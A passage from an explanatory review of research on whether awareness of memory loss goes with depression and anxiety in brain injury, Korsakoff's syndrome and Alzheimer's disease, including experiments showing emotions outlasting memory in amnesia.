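| Apathy | 30.0 | 31.8 | 29.1 |

Aware patients were more depressed and anxious than unaware ones. The effect sizes were close to 0.5, which counts as large, for aware patients with severe disability, and between 0.25 and 0.39 for those with milder disability. Even so, the average depression score in both aware groups was only mild. Apathy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it probably doesn't explain the unaware patients' better mood. In the Dutch residents with Korsakoff's syndrome, however, apathy was associated with unawareness.

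Some of these differences are significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the differences in depression and current anxiety between unaware patients and aware patients with milder disability would no longer be significant (p would be about 0.09 and 0.10), though the difference in usual anxiety would be. Also, five of the 13 questions used to measure awareness were about emotions, so low mood could itself make a patient look more aware.

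Quinzi, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *Post-traumatic amnesia is associated with increased arousal and reactivity symptoms*, studied 56 patients from the same hospital unit over the same period, so the two samples probably overlap heavily. Thirty-one had been through post-traumatic amnesia, a temporary state after severe injury in which people can't form continuous memories. In this group, less aware patients had fewer arousal symptoms, such as being irritable or easily startled (a correlation of −0.41). Quinzi and colleagues caution that unaware patients may have had such symptoms without noticing or reporting them.

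The 31 patients also had more arousal symptoms than the 25 who had never had post-traumatic amnesia. This is evidence against the old idea that people who can't remember an injury are spared its emotional effects. However, the 31 had been injured longer ago, an average of 184 days against 79, and arousal was higher in patients with older injuries. When the full analysis accounted for time since injury, disability and awareness, the difference between typical patients in the two groups was no longer significant.

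Other researchers have found the opposite relationship between insight and mood. *Neuroimaging and Psychometric Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment After Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that greater awareness went with less depression, higher self-esteem and better job prospects. The review also notes that more independent patients tended to have better awareness. This may be because patients who recover well regain both their awareness and the life they had before. If so, insight could be painful in itself and still be most common among patients who have less to be unhappy about.

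It is even less certain whether distress later falls. Godfrey and colleagues still found raised emotional problems at two to three years. In the study of 60 patients, time since injury was almost unrelated to depression, current anxiety or awareness, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.10. A.B.'s depression is recorded only for his early months, which suggests that it may have lifted, but this is a single case. Researchers would need to measure the same people's insight and mood repeatedly for several years to see whether those who learn that their memory has failed eventually adapt.

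### Memory loss and the losses that follow it

A patient who becomes depressed after learning about his amnesia may be upset about his memory or about the job and independence he lost with it. In the study of 60 patients, aware patients with more severe disability had somewhat higher anxiety and more post-traumatic stress than those with milder disability, but were not significantly more depressed. The researchers suggest that even small difficulties can distress people who fear they will never fully recover. Quinzi and colleagues found a stronger link in patients who had not had post-traumatic amnesia, with a correlation of 0.59 between disability and negative thoughts and mood. Neither study isolates memory, since only three of the 13 awareness questions concerned thinking or memory.

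People can also miss what they have lost without seeing why they lost it. *I’m Happy, Considering What I’ve Been Through*, a 2026 interview study of people with brain injuries, describes a man who seemed to have poor insight into his disabilities. He complained that there was nothing to do at home and that he no longer did his welding. The researchers thought his focus on the past might be a form of denial. A woman in the same study had recovered well physically, but psychological problems still affected her badly, so physical disability doesn't explain all the distress.

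Memory loss is easier to separate from its consequences in the case of a woman known as Angie than in the group studies. In 1985, when she was a 29-year-old special education teacher, she had an allergic reaction while driving and hit a telephone pole. Duff, Wszalek and colleagues (2008), in *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands*, tested her when she was 50. Her IQ was 126, but she scored 49 on a memory scale with an average of 100. They were struck by her insight into which of her memory abilities still worked and which didn't.

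Lemonick reports in *Forgotten, but Not Gone* that she floundered after the crash and lost her friends, her fiancé and her job. She then moved to a new town, returned to graduate school, married, helped to raise three stepchildren and worked as a project manager. Her amnesia remained profound, so better memory can't explain why her life improved. If she was happier, it was probably because she had regained a family, friends and work. Lemonick doesn't report any measure of her mood, though, and the patient was exceptionally able.

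Her insight also made her determined to hide the extent of her impairment from her colleagues, which she found exhausting. She eventually took early retirement. Someone with the same amnesia who was unaware of it would have felt no need to hide it, but could hardly have kept the job.

### What insight makes possible

Angie's success depended on methods that only a person who expects to forget would use. She kept colour-coded folders, a heavily annotated calendar and several copies of important information. In meetings she asked her staff to report one by one, took notes and repeated what they had said. They thought this was an open style of leadership. She learned the routes from home to the supermarket and to the children's schools by relentless practice, and if she met a detour she drove home.

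Group studies also link insight with better outcomes. The review *Impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (2021) found that 13 of 16 studies associated poor awareness with worse outcomes, including in rehabilitation and everyday functioning. *Insight and executive functions* adds that unaware patients use fewer compensatory strategies, set poorer goals and are less independent. A man who doesn't believe he forgets appointments won't check a calendar, and he may plan to return to a job he can no longer do.

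But insight may not be the only reason aware patients did better. The same review reports that more severe injuries usually go with poorer awareness, so unaware patients might have done worse anyway. Wilson (1996), in *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, found that age, the severity of the memory impairment and additional cognitive problems were important predictors of how people with memory impairments got on years later. J.C. was only 20 when he became amnesic, which may have helped him as much as his insight did.

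Patients can also learn to use memory aids partly by habit. *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory in a Patient* describes a woman with dense amnesia whose therapists gave her a datebook and a watch that chimed every hour to remind her to look at it. She and her family also made an album of labelled photographs of things she had done since her accident. She was still adding to it almost two years after leaving the programme because, she said, "it gives me a time-frame". A chiming watch can prompt someone who has forgotten that she has amnesia, but her reason for keeping the album suggests that she understood its purpose.

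Having something practical to do may also make the knowledge easier to bear. *Biopsychosocial factors of quality of life*, a 2023 review of research on traumatic brain injury, associates coping by active problem-solving with better quality of life than avoidance. Again, the direction of cause is uncertain, since it is easier to tackle problems when one isn't depressed. But the finding fits Angie, whose knowledge of her amnesia caused her grief but also let her work on the problem.

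### Raising awareness deliberately

Therapists can try to raise awareness by giving structured feedback, showing patients videos of themselves, or asking them to predict how well they will do on a task and then compare the prediction with the result. Changing what patients know would be a strong test of whether insight causes distress, as it would be in residents with Korsakoff's syndrome. Researchers could randomly assign unaware patients to awareness training or to therapy with as much social contact. They would need to measure mood as well as awareness and practical skills to detect any harm to mood, and to follow patients for months because a trial of only a few weeks could miss any later adjustment.

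*Emotional Status* recommends treating unawareness first and then offering psychological help for the anxiety and depression that may follow. The recommendation assumes that insight is worth some distress, which is plausible for a young patient who could return to work but less so for someone who will always live in a care home. The paper notes that researchers still disagree about how awareness training works.

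The reason a patient seems unaware also matters. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, argue that studies of traumatic brain injury have typically overlooked denial as a way of coping. Feedback may help a patient with anosognosia, but pressing the evidence on a patient in denial may take away his way of coping before he has another.

A patient with severe amnesia may also forget the feedback. *Insight and executive functions* reports that even people with other brain injuries, who may judge themselves accurately during a task, tend to go back to their old beliefs afterwards. Insight has to last to bring most of its benefits, since a person must expect to forget before he will write something down, but a moment of understanding is enough to cause pain. A therapist who explains the amnesia to a patient who can't retain the explanation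 could therefore upset him at every session without ever helping him to use a diary.

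## Alzheimer's disease: awareness, depression and anxiety

Researchers have far more data on awareness and mood in Alzheimer's disease than in brain injury. Memory fails gradually, over years, and patients differ widely in how much of the decline they notice. Gallingani and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 80% of patients are unaware of it, depending partly on the method and on how advanced the disease is. Cacciamani and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found that, compared with healthy people, awareness was about half a standard deviation lower in people with mild memory impairment and 1.4 standard deviations lower in people with mild Alzheimer's disease. These differences let researchers test whether the more aware patients are also more depressed and anxious.

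### What the reviews found

Gallingani and colleagues examined 46 studies of awareness and psychiatric symptoms, 40 of them on Alzheimer's disease. Twenty-eight of the Alzheimer's studies looked at depression. Most of these found that more aware patients were more depressed, but seven found no link and a few found that more aware patients were less depressed.

Azocar, Livingston and Huntley (2021), in *The Association Between Impaired Awareness and Depression, Anxiety, and Apathy*, reviewed 27 studies of mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Of the 23 that measured depression, 13 found more depression in aware patients, eight found no link and two found less. Ten of the 13 studies they rated high-quality found more depression in aware patients, compared with three of the 10 they rated moderate-quality. All four studies that measured anxiety found more anxiety in aware patients.

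The two reviews sometimes disagree about what a study found. Azocar and colleagues count a study of 89 patients by Lacerda and colleagues as finding more depression in aware patients, whereas Gallingani and colleagues count it as finding less. The reverse is true for a study of 42 patients by Nakaaki and colleagues. A high score means more awareness on some scales and less on others, so a reviewer can easily misread a result. Reversing how Azocar and colleagues classified both studies would leave their total of 13 unchanged, so the overall result doesn't depend on which review is right.

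Counting studies also ignores how strong the link is. Azocar and colleagues give correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the studies that found a link. The 0.7 comes from only 12 patients, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Two other studies found correlations of 0.58 in 23 patients and 0.29 in 84. Vogel and colleagues studied 321 patients and found a correlation of only 0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. This pattern would arise if journals published small studies mainly when their results were striking. However, a study of 141 patients found correlations of 0.46 in mild dementia and 0.36 in moderate dementia, so the link doesn't disappear in every larger sample.

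Vogel and colleagues also measured depression differently, using the Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia, which relies heavily on an interview with the carer. The studies with stronger correlations used patients' own answers. Whatever the reason for the different results, awareness is at most one of many influences on mood. A correlation of 0.3 means that awareness accounts for only 9% of the variation in depression (0.3² = 0.09).

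Some of the studies that found no link between awareness and depression had little chance of finding one. Zilli and Damasceno (2007), in *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, studied 21 patients and published each person's scores. Of the 17 who had a score on the Cornell depression scale, which goes up to 38, 15 scored 0 or 1 and nobody scored above 3. Hardly anyone was depressed, so the study could not show whether depressed patients were more aware. Satler and Tomaz (2013), in *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients*, also studied 21 patients and excluded anyone with significant depression.

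### Which patients, and what kind of low mood?

Horning and colleagues' study of 107 outpatients, *Insight in Alzheimer's disease and its relation to psychiatric and behavioral disturbances* (2013), appears to be cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers measured everyone at one point in time. Azocar and colleagues classify it that way, and its abstract mentions no follow-up. Gallingani and colleagues instead describe it as longitudinal, with awareness at the start predicting who later became depressed or anxious, which would be valuable evidence about cause. They may have misread the word "predict". In a regression analysis, one variable predicts another if knowing the first improves a guess about the second, even if researchers measured both on the same day.

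Horning and colleagues found that patients with better insight were more depressed and anxious, and general cognitive ability did not explain this. The effects were small. Azocar and colleagues report the study's F values as 6.0 for depressed mood and 4.8 for anxiety. If these values test insight alone, insight explained about 5% of the variation in each symptom that remained after accounting for cognition. Horning and colleagues also rated insight, depression and anxiety on the same scale, so a clinician's general impression of a patient could have affected all three ratings.

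A study of 104 patients by Cines and colleagues raises a similar problem. Gallingani and colleagues report that awareness predicted depression and depression predicted awareness. This sounds like evidence that each affects the other, but the study was cross-sectional, and in such data a link usually runs both ways automatically. With two variables, the test statistic is:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

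Here r is the correlation and n is the number of patients. The formula treats awareness and depression identically, so a correlation of 0.25 in 104 patients gives a statistically significant t of about 2.6 whether the researcher predicts depression from awareness or awareness from depression.

Van Vliet and colleagues studied 142 people with young-onset Alzheimer's disease (typical age 62) and 126 with late-onset disease (typical age 79). Aware patients were more depressed in both groups, but the link between awareness and depression was stronger in the younger group. Gallingani and colleagues note that younger patients are more likely to have jobs and families to look after, so understanding the diagnosis may mean foreseeing greater losses. Alternatively, bereavement and physical illness may depress older people whether or not they are aware of their dementia, which would weaken the link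 in that group.

The link also appears before dementia. Kelleher and colleagues studied 75 people with mild cognitive impairment and found more depression and anxiety in those with preserved insight. In Parkinson's disease, Orfei and colleagues found the link in patients with normal cognition or mild impairment but not in those with dementia. Awareness may matter less to mood late in a disease, but the link could also be harder to detect then, because few people with advanced dementia remain fully aware and answers to questionnaires are less reliable at that stage.

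The link between awareness and depression also seems to depend on the kind of depression. Migliorelli, Teson and colleagues (1995), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Dysthymia and Major Depression*, examined 103 patients with Alzheimer's disease and found that 51% were depressed, including 28% with dysthymia, a milder depression that usually lasts a long time. Zilli and Damasceno report that the patients with dysthymia in this study had better insight than those with major depression or no depression. In a separate study of 73 patients, the same group found less dysthymia in unaware patients but no such difference in major depression. Aalten, Van Valen and colleagues (2005), in *Awareness in dementia*, reviewed the wider literature and also concluded that dysthymia is probably related to awareness while major depression is not.

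Some researchers suggest that dysthymia, a milder form of depression, is an emotional reaction to losing one's abilities, whereas major depression has more to do with changes in the brain. A study of 42 patients by Troisi and colleagues fits this idea: more aware patients had more of the psychological symptoms of depression but not more of the bodily ones. If the idea is right, awareness makes some patients sad without causing major depression, and studies that combine the two conditions will underestimate the effect of awareness on dysthymia.

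The link between depression and awareness also depends on which problems patients are aware of. In a study of 55 patients by Chen and colleagues, those with higher depression scores were less likely to be unaware of their memory problems (odds ratio 0.74), but depression was unrelated to awareness of behavioural changes. A study of 170 patients found the same difference between cognitive and behavioural problems. One would expect this if patients mind their failing memory more than their changed behaviour. However, someone who is unaware of having become rude or impulsive may also have lost the ability to care about it.

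For anxiety, the results are more consistent but come from fewer studies. Clare and colleagues divided 101 patients into groups by awareness and found less anxiety in the low-awareness group than in the moderate one, but no significant difference in depression. The study of 88 patients that linked awareness to anxiety rather than depression found a correlation of about 0.3 that persisted over an average of 21 months. *Awareness, apathy, and depression in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment* (Jacus, 2017) compared 20 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 20 with mild cognitive impairment, and found that more aware patients tended to be more anxious (a correlation of about 0.4) and more depressed. Anxiety concerns what may happen, so a person who expects to get worse might plausibly feel it even before becoming depressed.

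### Who reports the depression?

If unaware patients overlook their low mood as well as their memory loss, they will seem less depressed on questionnaires even if they suffer just as much.

The best evidence of this problem comes from Verhülsdonk and colleagues' study of 47 patients, in which unawareness was linked with more depression only when informants rated the depression. Unawareness had correlations of about 0.5 with two informant ratings of low mood. Gallingani and colleagues write that the link also reversed in the study of 12 patients when informants rated the depression. But in their table they call this a correlation with "caregivers' depression", which could mean that the carers themselves were depressed. If so, the finding concerns the strain of looking after someone who denies being ill, and only one of the two studies shows a reversal.

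Verhülsdonk and colleagues' result may also overstate how depressed unaware patients are. Informants supplied both the depression ratings and one of the two ratings compared in the discrepancy score, so a relative who overstates a patient's problems would raise both the depression and unawareness scores.

Kelleher and colleagues faced the same bias, since they also used a discrepancy score and measured mood partly with the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a questionnaire for informants. They still found more depression in the patients with better insight. Van Vliet and colleagues used the inventory too, and in a study of 36 patients by Seltzer and colleagues, carers again rated the more aware patients as more depressed. Under-reporting by patients therefore can't explain the whole link. It may well explain part of it, because studies that relied on informants, such as that of Vogel and colleagues,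 have been less consistent than those that asked the patients.

Moulinet, Touron and colleagues (2022) ran into the same difficulty in *Depressive Symptoms Have Distinct Relationships With Neuroimaging Biomarkers*. They studied 56 patients with mild impairment or dementia whose brain scans showed amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. None had major depression. Unexpectedly, patients with more depressive symptoms had better memories, with a correlation of 0.36, and were more aware of their difficulties. The researchers considered two explanations. Patients with worse memories might be less troubled because they don't know about their deficits, or they might be just as depressed and not know it. The link with memory may not be reliable, because it was no longer significant when the researchers left out patients without any depressive symptoms.

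### When pessimism looks like insight

Low mood may also make patients seem more aware than they are, because rating themselves more harshly brings their answers closer to their carer's. The cases in this table are invented, and higher ratings again mean more difficulties.

| Invented case | Carer's rating | Patient's rating | Discrepancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith, before her depression | 42 | 20 | 22 |
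| Edith, while depressed | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| Frank, who knows he has Alzheimer's disease | 42 | 32 | 10 |

With a cut-off of 14, Edith counts as unaware before her depression and as aware during it. Her score changed because she thinks worse of her cooking, her letters and her memory than she used to, though she has learned nothing about her disease. It now matches the score of Frank, who isn't depressed and knows exactly what is wrong.

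This effect could make awareness and depression appear linked even if awareness had not depressed anybody. Suppose a study includes 100 patients like Edith, all equally ignorant of their disease, and 30 of them are depressed. The 30 would score 10 and the other 70 would score 22. The researchers would then classify all the depressed patients, and only them, as "aware".

Ratings of abilities that the disease has spared could help tell Edith from Frank, which a total score would not do. Edith would probably underrate these abilities too, whereas Frank's complaints should match his actual failures.

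Some evidence suggests that low mood distorts self-ratings in this way. Lehrner and colleagues compared people's complaints about their memory with their test results. Those who complained more than their results justified were also more depressed, even among 211 healthy controls. The controls had no memory disorder, so their low mood can't have been a reaction to discovering one. But they might have mistaken normal lapses for a memory problem, and that false belief might have lowered their mood.

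Moulinet and colleagues' study included 35 people who had gone to a memory clinic because they thought their memory was declining, although their test results were normal. Their average depression score was 3.8 out of 60, almost the same as the impaired patients' 3.6 and well above the controls' 0.9. Some may have had functional cognitive disorder, but others may have noticed a real decline too slight for the tests to detect. Among those who had a scan, people with higher depression scores had more amyloid.

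Other findings are hard to explain by pessimism alone. Migliorelli and colleagues found better insight in patients with dysthymia than in those with major depression, the opposite of what we would expect if low mood simply made people rate themselves more harshly. Cines and colleagues tested the explanation directly and found that negative self-ratings did not account for the link between awareness and depression. Several studies that found the link also used a clinician's judgement of awareness, which avoids the arithmetic in the table. A clinician could still mistake Edith's gloomy complaints for insight, but could also ask her whether she knows why she forgets things.

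### Following patients over time

To find out whether awareness lowers mood or low mood changes how patients rate themselves, researchers would ideally measure both at each visit and fit two equations:

later depression = a + b × earlier depression + c × earlier awareness

later awareness = d + e × earlier awareness + f × earlier depression

If awareness lowers mood, c should be positive, meaning that of two equally depressed patients, the more aware one is likely to be more depressed a year later. If low mood makes patients appear more aware, f may be positive. But low mood could affect self-ratings only while it lasts, so yearly visits might not detect this effect.

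The best evidence that awareness precedes depression and anxiety comes from *Awareness and behavioral problems in dementia patients* (2006), a Dutch study that followed 199 people with dementia for 18 months. Patients who were more aware at the start had more depression and anxiety a year later, though their symptoms were generally too mild for a diagnosis. At the first assessment, the more aware patients had less psychosis and apathy, but the researchers report no link between awareness and depression. The more aware patients therefore probably didn't start out much more depressed than the others.

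Smaller studies have not confirmed this. In *The Independence Between Awareness and Cognitive Decline in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2015), researchers assessed 69 people with mild Alzheimer's disease twice, a year apart. Azocar and colleagues report correlations between awareness and depression of 0.12 at the first visit and 0.25 at the second, neither statistically significant.

The newest study also found no sign that unawareness protects patients from depression. *Association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in Alzheimer’s disease dementia patients* (Fawzy, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used data from a large North American research project on 112 patients whose relatives or friends reported a clear decline in memory. Of these patients, 59 consistently reported a similar decline themselves and 53 consistently did not. At the start, informants reported depression in 32% of the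 aware patients and 40% of the unaware ones, and anxiety in 17% and 28% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Fawzy and colleagues then looked at who developed each symptom, excluding patients who already had it. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly new cases appear in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that unaware patients developed the symptom more slowly.

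| New symptom | Hazard ratio for unaware patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.23 | 0.45–3.34 |
| Anxiety | 0.85 | 0.38–1.94 |
| Apathy | 2.82 | 1.32–6.05 |

The intervals for depression and anxiety are very wide. The results are consistent with unawareness halving the rate of new depression or tripling it. Only apathy clearly developed faster in unaware patients, and that result was no longer significant after correction for the number of symptoms tested.

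The study's design may also have hidden a protective effect. The research project excluded people with high depression scores at enrollment, and Fawzy and colleagues then left out anyone with existing depression from the analysis of new cases. If learning about the disease makes people depressed within weeks, the study would have missed many of them. Follow-up was also short, typically about a year.

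Fawzy and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by starting earlier in the disease, in a larger study of 237 people with mild cognitive impairment. They report that seven of 12 psychiatric symptoms, including apathy, agitation and delusions, appeared sooner in the unaware patients, but depression and anxiety did not. Unawareness seems to come with more behavioural problems over time, but this study doesn't show that it delays depression.

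There is less evidence on whether depression affects later awareness. Turró-Garriga and colleagues followed 177 patients for a year to see who became unaware, stayed unaware or regained awareness. Azocar and colleagues report no significant link between these changes and depression. This does not support the idea that low mood produces lasting insight, but patients may still rate themselves more harshly while they are depressed.

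Follow-up studies can examine whether depression lifts as awareness fades. Starkstein, Chemerinski and colleagues (1997), in *Prospective longitudinal study of depression and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, reassessed 62 patients after an average of 16 months and found that unawareness had increased significantly. Only 28% of the patients who began with dysthymia were still depressed, close to the 21% of initially non-depressed patients who had become depressed. By contrast, 58% of those who began with major depression were still depressed. Awareness also declined in the Dutch study. *The course of neuropsychiatric symptoms in dementia. Part I*, which appears to describe the same 199 patients, reports that depression became less severe over two years while apathy increased.

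These trends would be expected if patients stopped grieving as they became less aware of their illness, but two averages can change together without one causing the other. Some patients may have got used to the diagnosis, recovered with treatment or become too apathetic to seem sad. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether mood improved most in the patients whose awareness fell most. Fawzy and colleagues also cite a study with longer follow-up in which awareness stayed stable as the disease progressed, and such patients would be a useful comparison group.

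*Anosognosia Is a Significant Predictor of Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease* studied 213 patients and found that those who were unaware at the start were more apathetic later. Frontal lobe damage may cause both the unawareness and the apathy, as it may in Korsakoff's syndrome. An unaware patient's lack of sadness may therefore come from apathy rather than from not knowing about the illness.

Awareness probably makes some patients sadder and more anxious. The Dutch study is the only one of these with a clear result in either direction, and it suggests that awareness comes before low mood. But the effect is probably modest, and part of the link seen in surveys that assessed patients only once may come from patients who overlook their depression or whose depression makes them seem insightful.

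### Does awareness make life worse?

*Examining the Pathways Between Self-Awareness and Well-Being* (Cines and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among 104 patients who were not clinically depressed, awareness of memory loss was directly associated with depressed mood but not with quality of life. Awareness was associated with poorer quality of life only indirectly, through depressed mood.

Researchers calculate such an indirect effect by multiplying the two steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that aware patients score 2 points higher for depression than unaware ones, and that each extra point of depression is associated with a quality-of-life score 1.5 points lower. The indirect effect is then 2 × (−1.5) = −3 points. If there is no direct effect, an aware patient and an unaware patient who are equally depressed should rate their quality of life equally. In that case, treating a patient's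 depression could remove the harm without taking away her understanding of her condition, which she may need to accept help and plan ahead.

The calculation assumes that awareness affects mood and that mood affects quality of life. Cines and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they could not test the order. A depressed patient might think badly of both her memory and her life, which would produce similar results even if awareness did no harm. Many quality-of-life questionnaires also include questions about mood, so part of the link between mood and quality of life may be the same feeling measured twice.

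Cines and colleagues also tested whether general psychological distress or the severity of the memory loss explained why aware patients were more depressed. Neither did, and they concluded that the depressed mood did not appear to be a direct psychological reaction to awareness of memory loss. This is a reason for caution about assuming that awareness makes patients depressed, but a questionnaire about general distress could easily miss sadness about one particular loss, especially in people whose depressive symptoms were mild.

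## The Iowa film experiments: feelings that outlast memory

Surveys can show that insight and low mood go together, but not whether people must remember what upset them to stay upset. An experimenter can test this by making people with amnesia sad, waiting until they forget the cause, and then asking how they feel.

*Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) reports an experiment at the University of Iowa with five people who had severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Each patient watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy clips on another. The sad clips included a funeral in *Steel Magnolias* and scenes of dementia in *The Notebook*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. The happy ones included practical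 jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos*.

According to NEJM Clinician, patients rated their feelings half an hour before the films, then within 5 minutes, at 10 to 20 minutes, and at 20 to 30 minutes after the films ended. Five to ten minutes after the films, they took a memory test that included recognising pictures. Observers also recorded patients' reactions during the films, which gave the researchers evidence beyond the questionnaires that the clips had affected the patients. Five healthy people took part for comparison.

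The patients cried or frowned at the sad clips and laughed at the happy ones. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, most could recall only a handful of details minutes later, while the healthy participants remembered six to eight times as many. But all five patients still felt the emotion.

The clearest case is a woman known as Am1, whom the sad films made cry for several minutes. Afterwards she couldn't recall any details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour. Feinstein said in Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010) that healthy people's feelings fade with time, whereas in two of the patients sadness did not. Another woman, Am2, said in an interview that she simply accepts good feelings, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why".

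The patients' happiness lasted about as long as the healthy participants', but their sadness lasted longer. Am1's case alone is enough to show that a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause, but five patients are far too few to establish how often this happens in amnesia, or how much longer sadness lasts than it would in someone who remembers the films.

### Films and songs in Alzheimer's disease

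In 2014 Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel repeated the experiment with 17 people who had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. Neuroscience News' *Alzheimer's Patients Can Still Feel the Emotion* reports that four patients could recall no facts about the films about five minutes later, and that one patient didn't remember watching any. Patients nevertheless reported increased sadness or happiness for up to 30 minutes. According to results quoted by the blogger Neuroskeptic in *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains*, all four patients who recalled nothing still felt sad after the memory test, and three still did 30 minutes after the films.

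Reschke-Hernández, Belfi and colleagues (2020), in *Hooked on a Feeling*, used music instead. They asked 20 people with Alzheimer's disease, nearly all at a very mild or mild stage, and 19 healthy people to list songs that made them sad. Each participant then heard four and a half minutes of clips from their own list. Sadness, rated from 0 to 100, was about 18 points above its starting level just after the music and still 13 points above it at the last rating, 20 to 25 minutes later. Seven patients couldn't recall any of the sad songs, and three of them didn't remember hearing music at all. Five of the seven still reported a 25 to 50% increase in sadness for up to 20 minutes.

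The researchers asked patients who had forgotten the sad songs why they felt the way they did. One answered, "I think my dog died." Another was worried about the future, and a third thought that something had happened but didn't know what. People can evidently attribute a lingering feeling to the wrong cause. A patient who is sad for a reason she has forgotten might therefore blame her memory loss when a doctor asks about it, and wrongly appear to be grieving over it.

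Songs can also revive old memories, which people with mild Alzheimer's disease often retain. A woman might forget the song that reminded her of her late husband but go on thinking about him, and so still know what she was sad about. The result for films is easier to interpret, because a patient who has forgotten a fictional funeral has less reason to keep thinking about a death.

### Stories in Korsakoff's syndrome

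At Bangor University in Wales, Marian Stanciu and colleagues tested whether patients retain particular emotions or only a vague sense of feeling good or bad. In *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* (2018), they read 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy controls four short stories, each meant to cause a different emotion: anger, fear, sadness or happiness. Turnbull (2018), in *Remembering and feeling*, quotes one control's account of the sad story, in which a sick dog drops dead in a park in front of a boy whose brother had died in a fall on a mountain trip.

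After 30 minutes, the patients' memory of the stories was severely impaired, but they could still feel the particular emotions about as intensely as the controls did (Stanciu, 2015, *Emotional memory for basic emotions in amnesia*). In both groups, the intensity of these emotions was also related to executive function, the abilities used to plan and switch between tasks. This suggests that how strongly people feel a past event depends on more than how well they remember it.

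Stanciu describes the emotions as "re-experienced", so they may have returned after half an hour rather than continued throughout. A person is also unlikely to stay angry, frightened, sad and happy at once. The study is good evidence that people can forget a story without losing its emotional effect. It is weaker evidence than the film experiments that a feeling can continue without a break.

### Does forgetting make sadness last longer?

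The Iowa researchers also make the stronger claim that forgetting prolongs sadness. They suggest that people who feel sad for no obvious reason search for a cause, and that when patients with amnesia can't find one, they focus more on the feeling, which makes it last longer. Am2's remark fits this account. Scientific American quotes the researchers' warning that erasing memories might prolong distress.

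Their main statistical evidence comes from the 2014 study, in which people who remembered less of the sad films were sadder at the final rating (a correlation of −0.37, which means memory accounts for about 14% of the variation in sadness). But the correlation pools patients and controls, 34 people in all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every control remembers 20 details and rates their sadness at 10, and every patient remembers 4 and rates theirs at 25. The correlation would then be perfect, even if the patients were sadder only because they had a brain disease or found the testing stressful.

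Studying each group separately avoids this problem. Turnbull reports that in the Korsakoff experiment, the strength of people's emotions was unrelated to how accurately they recalled the stories, both within the patient group and within the control group. *Dissociable contributions of amygdala and hippocampus to emotion and memory* (Guzmán-Vélez, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found no significant difference in lasting emotion between 12 people with Alzheimer's disease and 12 healthy people who watched sad and happy films, although a study this small could easily miss one.

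| People tested | Cause of the sadness | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with hippocampal damage, 5 controls (2010) | Films | Patients' sadness lasted longer |
| 17 with Alzheimer's disease, 17 controls (2014) | Films | Worse memory went with more sadness at the last rating |
| 12 with Alzheimer's disease, 12 controls (2016) | Films | No significant difference |
| 20 with Korsakoff's syndrome, 20 controls (2018) | Stories | Similar intensity after 30 minutes |
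| 20 with Alzheimer's disease, 19 controls (2020) | Songs | Controls sadder at first, similar later |

In the music study, sadness at first rose much more in the controls than in the patients, but the two groups were similar by the second rating after the music. The patients' sadness therefore faded more slowly, which might support the Iowa account, but the controls' sadness also fell from a higher peak.

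Even if sadness lasts longer in some patients, forgetting may not be the reason. Feinstein's doctoral thesis, *Examination of the limbic system's role in emotional experience* (2012), tracked how quickly people's emotions returned to normal in the three minutes after a film clip. Patients with damage confined to the hippocampus recovered unusually slowly. So did patients with damage confined to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Damage there doesn't usually cause profound amnesia, so these patients probably still remembered the clip. Both regions may help to calm emotions, in which case hippocampal damage could prolong sadness independently of the forgetting it causes.

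Other patients in the thesis had extensive damage on both sides of the brain, including the inner temporal lobes and the insula. They felt the emotions strongly during the films but were back to normal within 60 seconds, so sadness does not linger in every case of amnesia. E.P. and H.M. also had extensive damage to the inner temporal lobes, so their feelings may have faded faster than Am1's, which would help to explain why they seemed calm. H.M. did remain uneasy throughout his journey to Boston, but the researchers' repeated explanations may have kept renewing his concern.

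The amygdala may also affect how long a feeling lasts. In the 2016 study, people with a smaller amygdala had more lasting sadness and less lasting happiness. Patients with hippocampal damage may also be more emotional in general. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients and their relatives rated the patients as more emotional and socially anxious since their illness, and that the patients seem to score higher for anxiety and depression. It adds that little is known about how hippocampal damage affects emotional control.

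Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, told National Geographic that the Iowa researchers could easily have tested their explanation by telling participants why they were sad. She thought the data were strong but was disappointed that they hadn't done this. Researchers could randomly choose half of the patients and remind them every few minutes that they had watched a sad film. If the search for a cause prolongs sadness, the reminded patients should recover sooner. The reminders would have to be bland, because describing the funeral could make the patients sad again.

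### How far the ratings can be trusted

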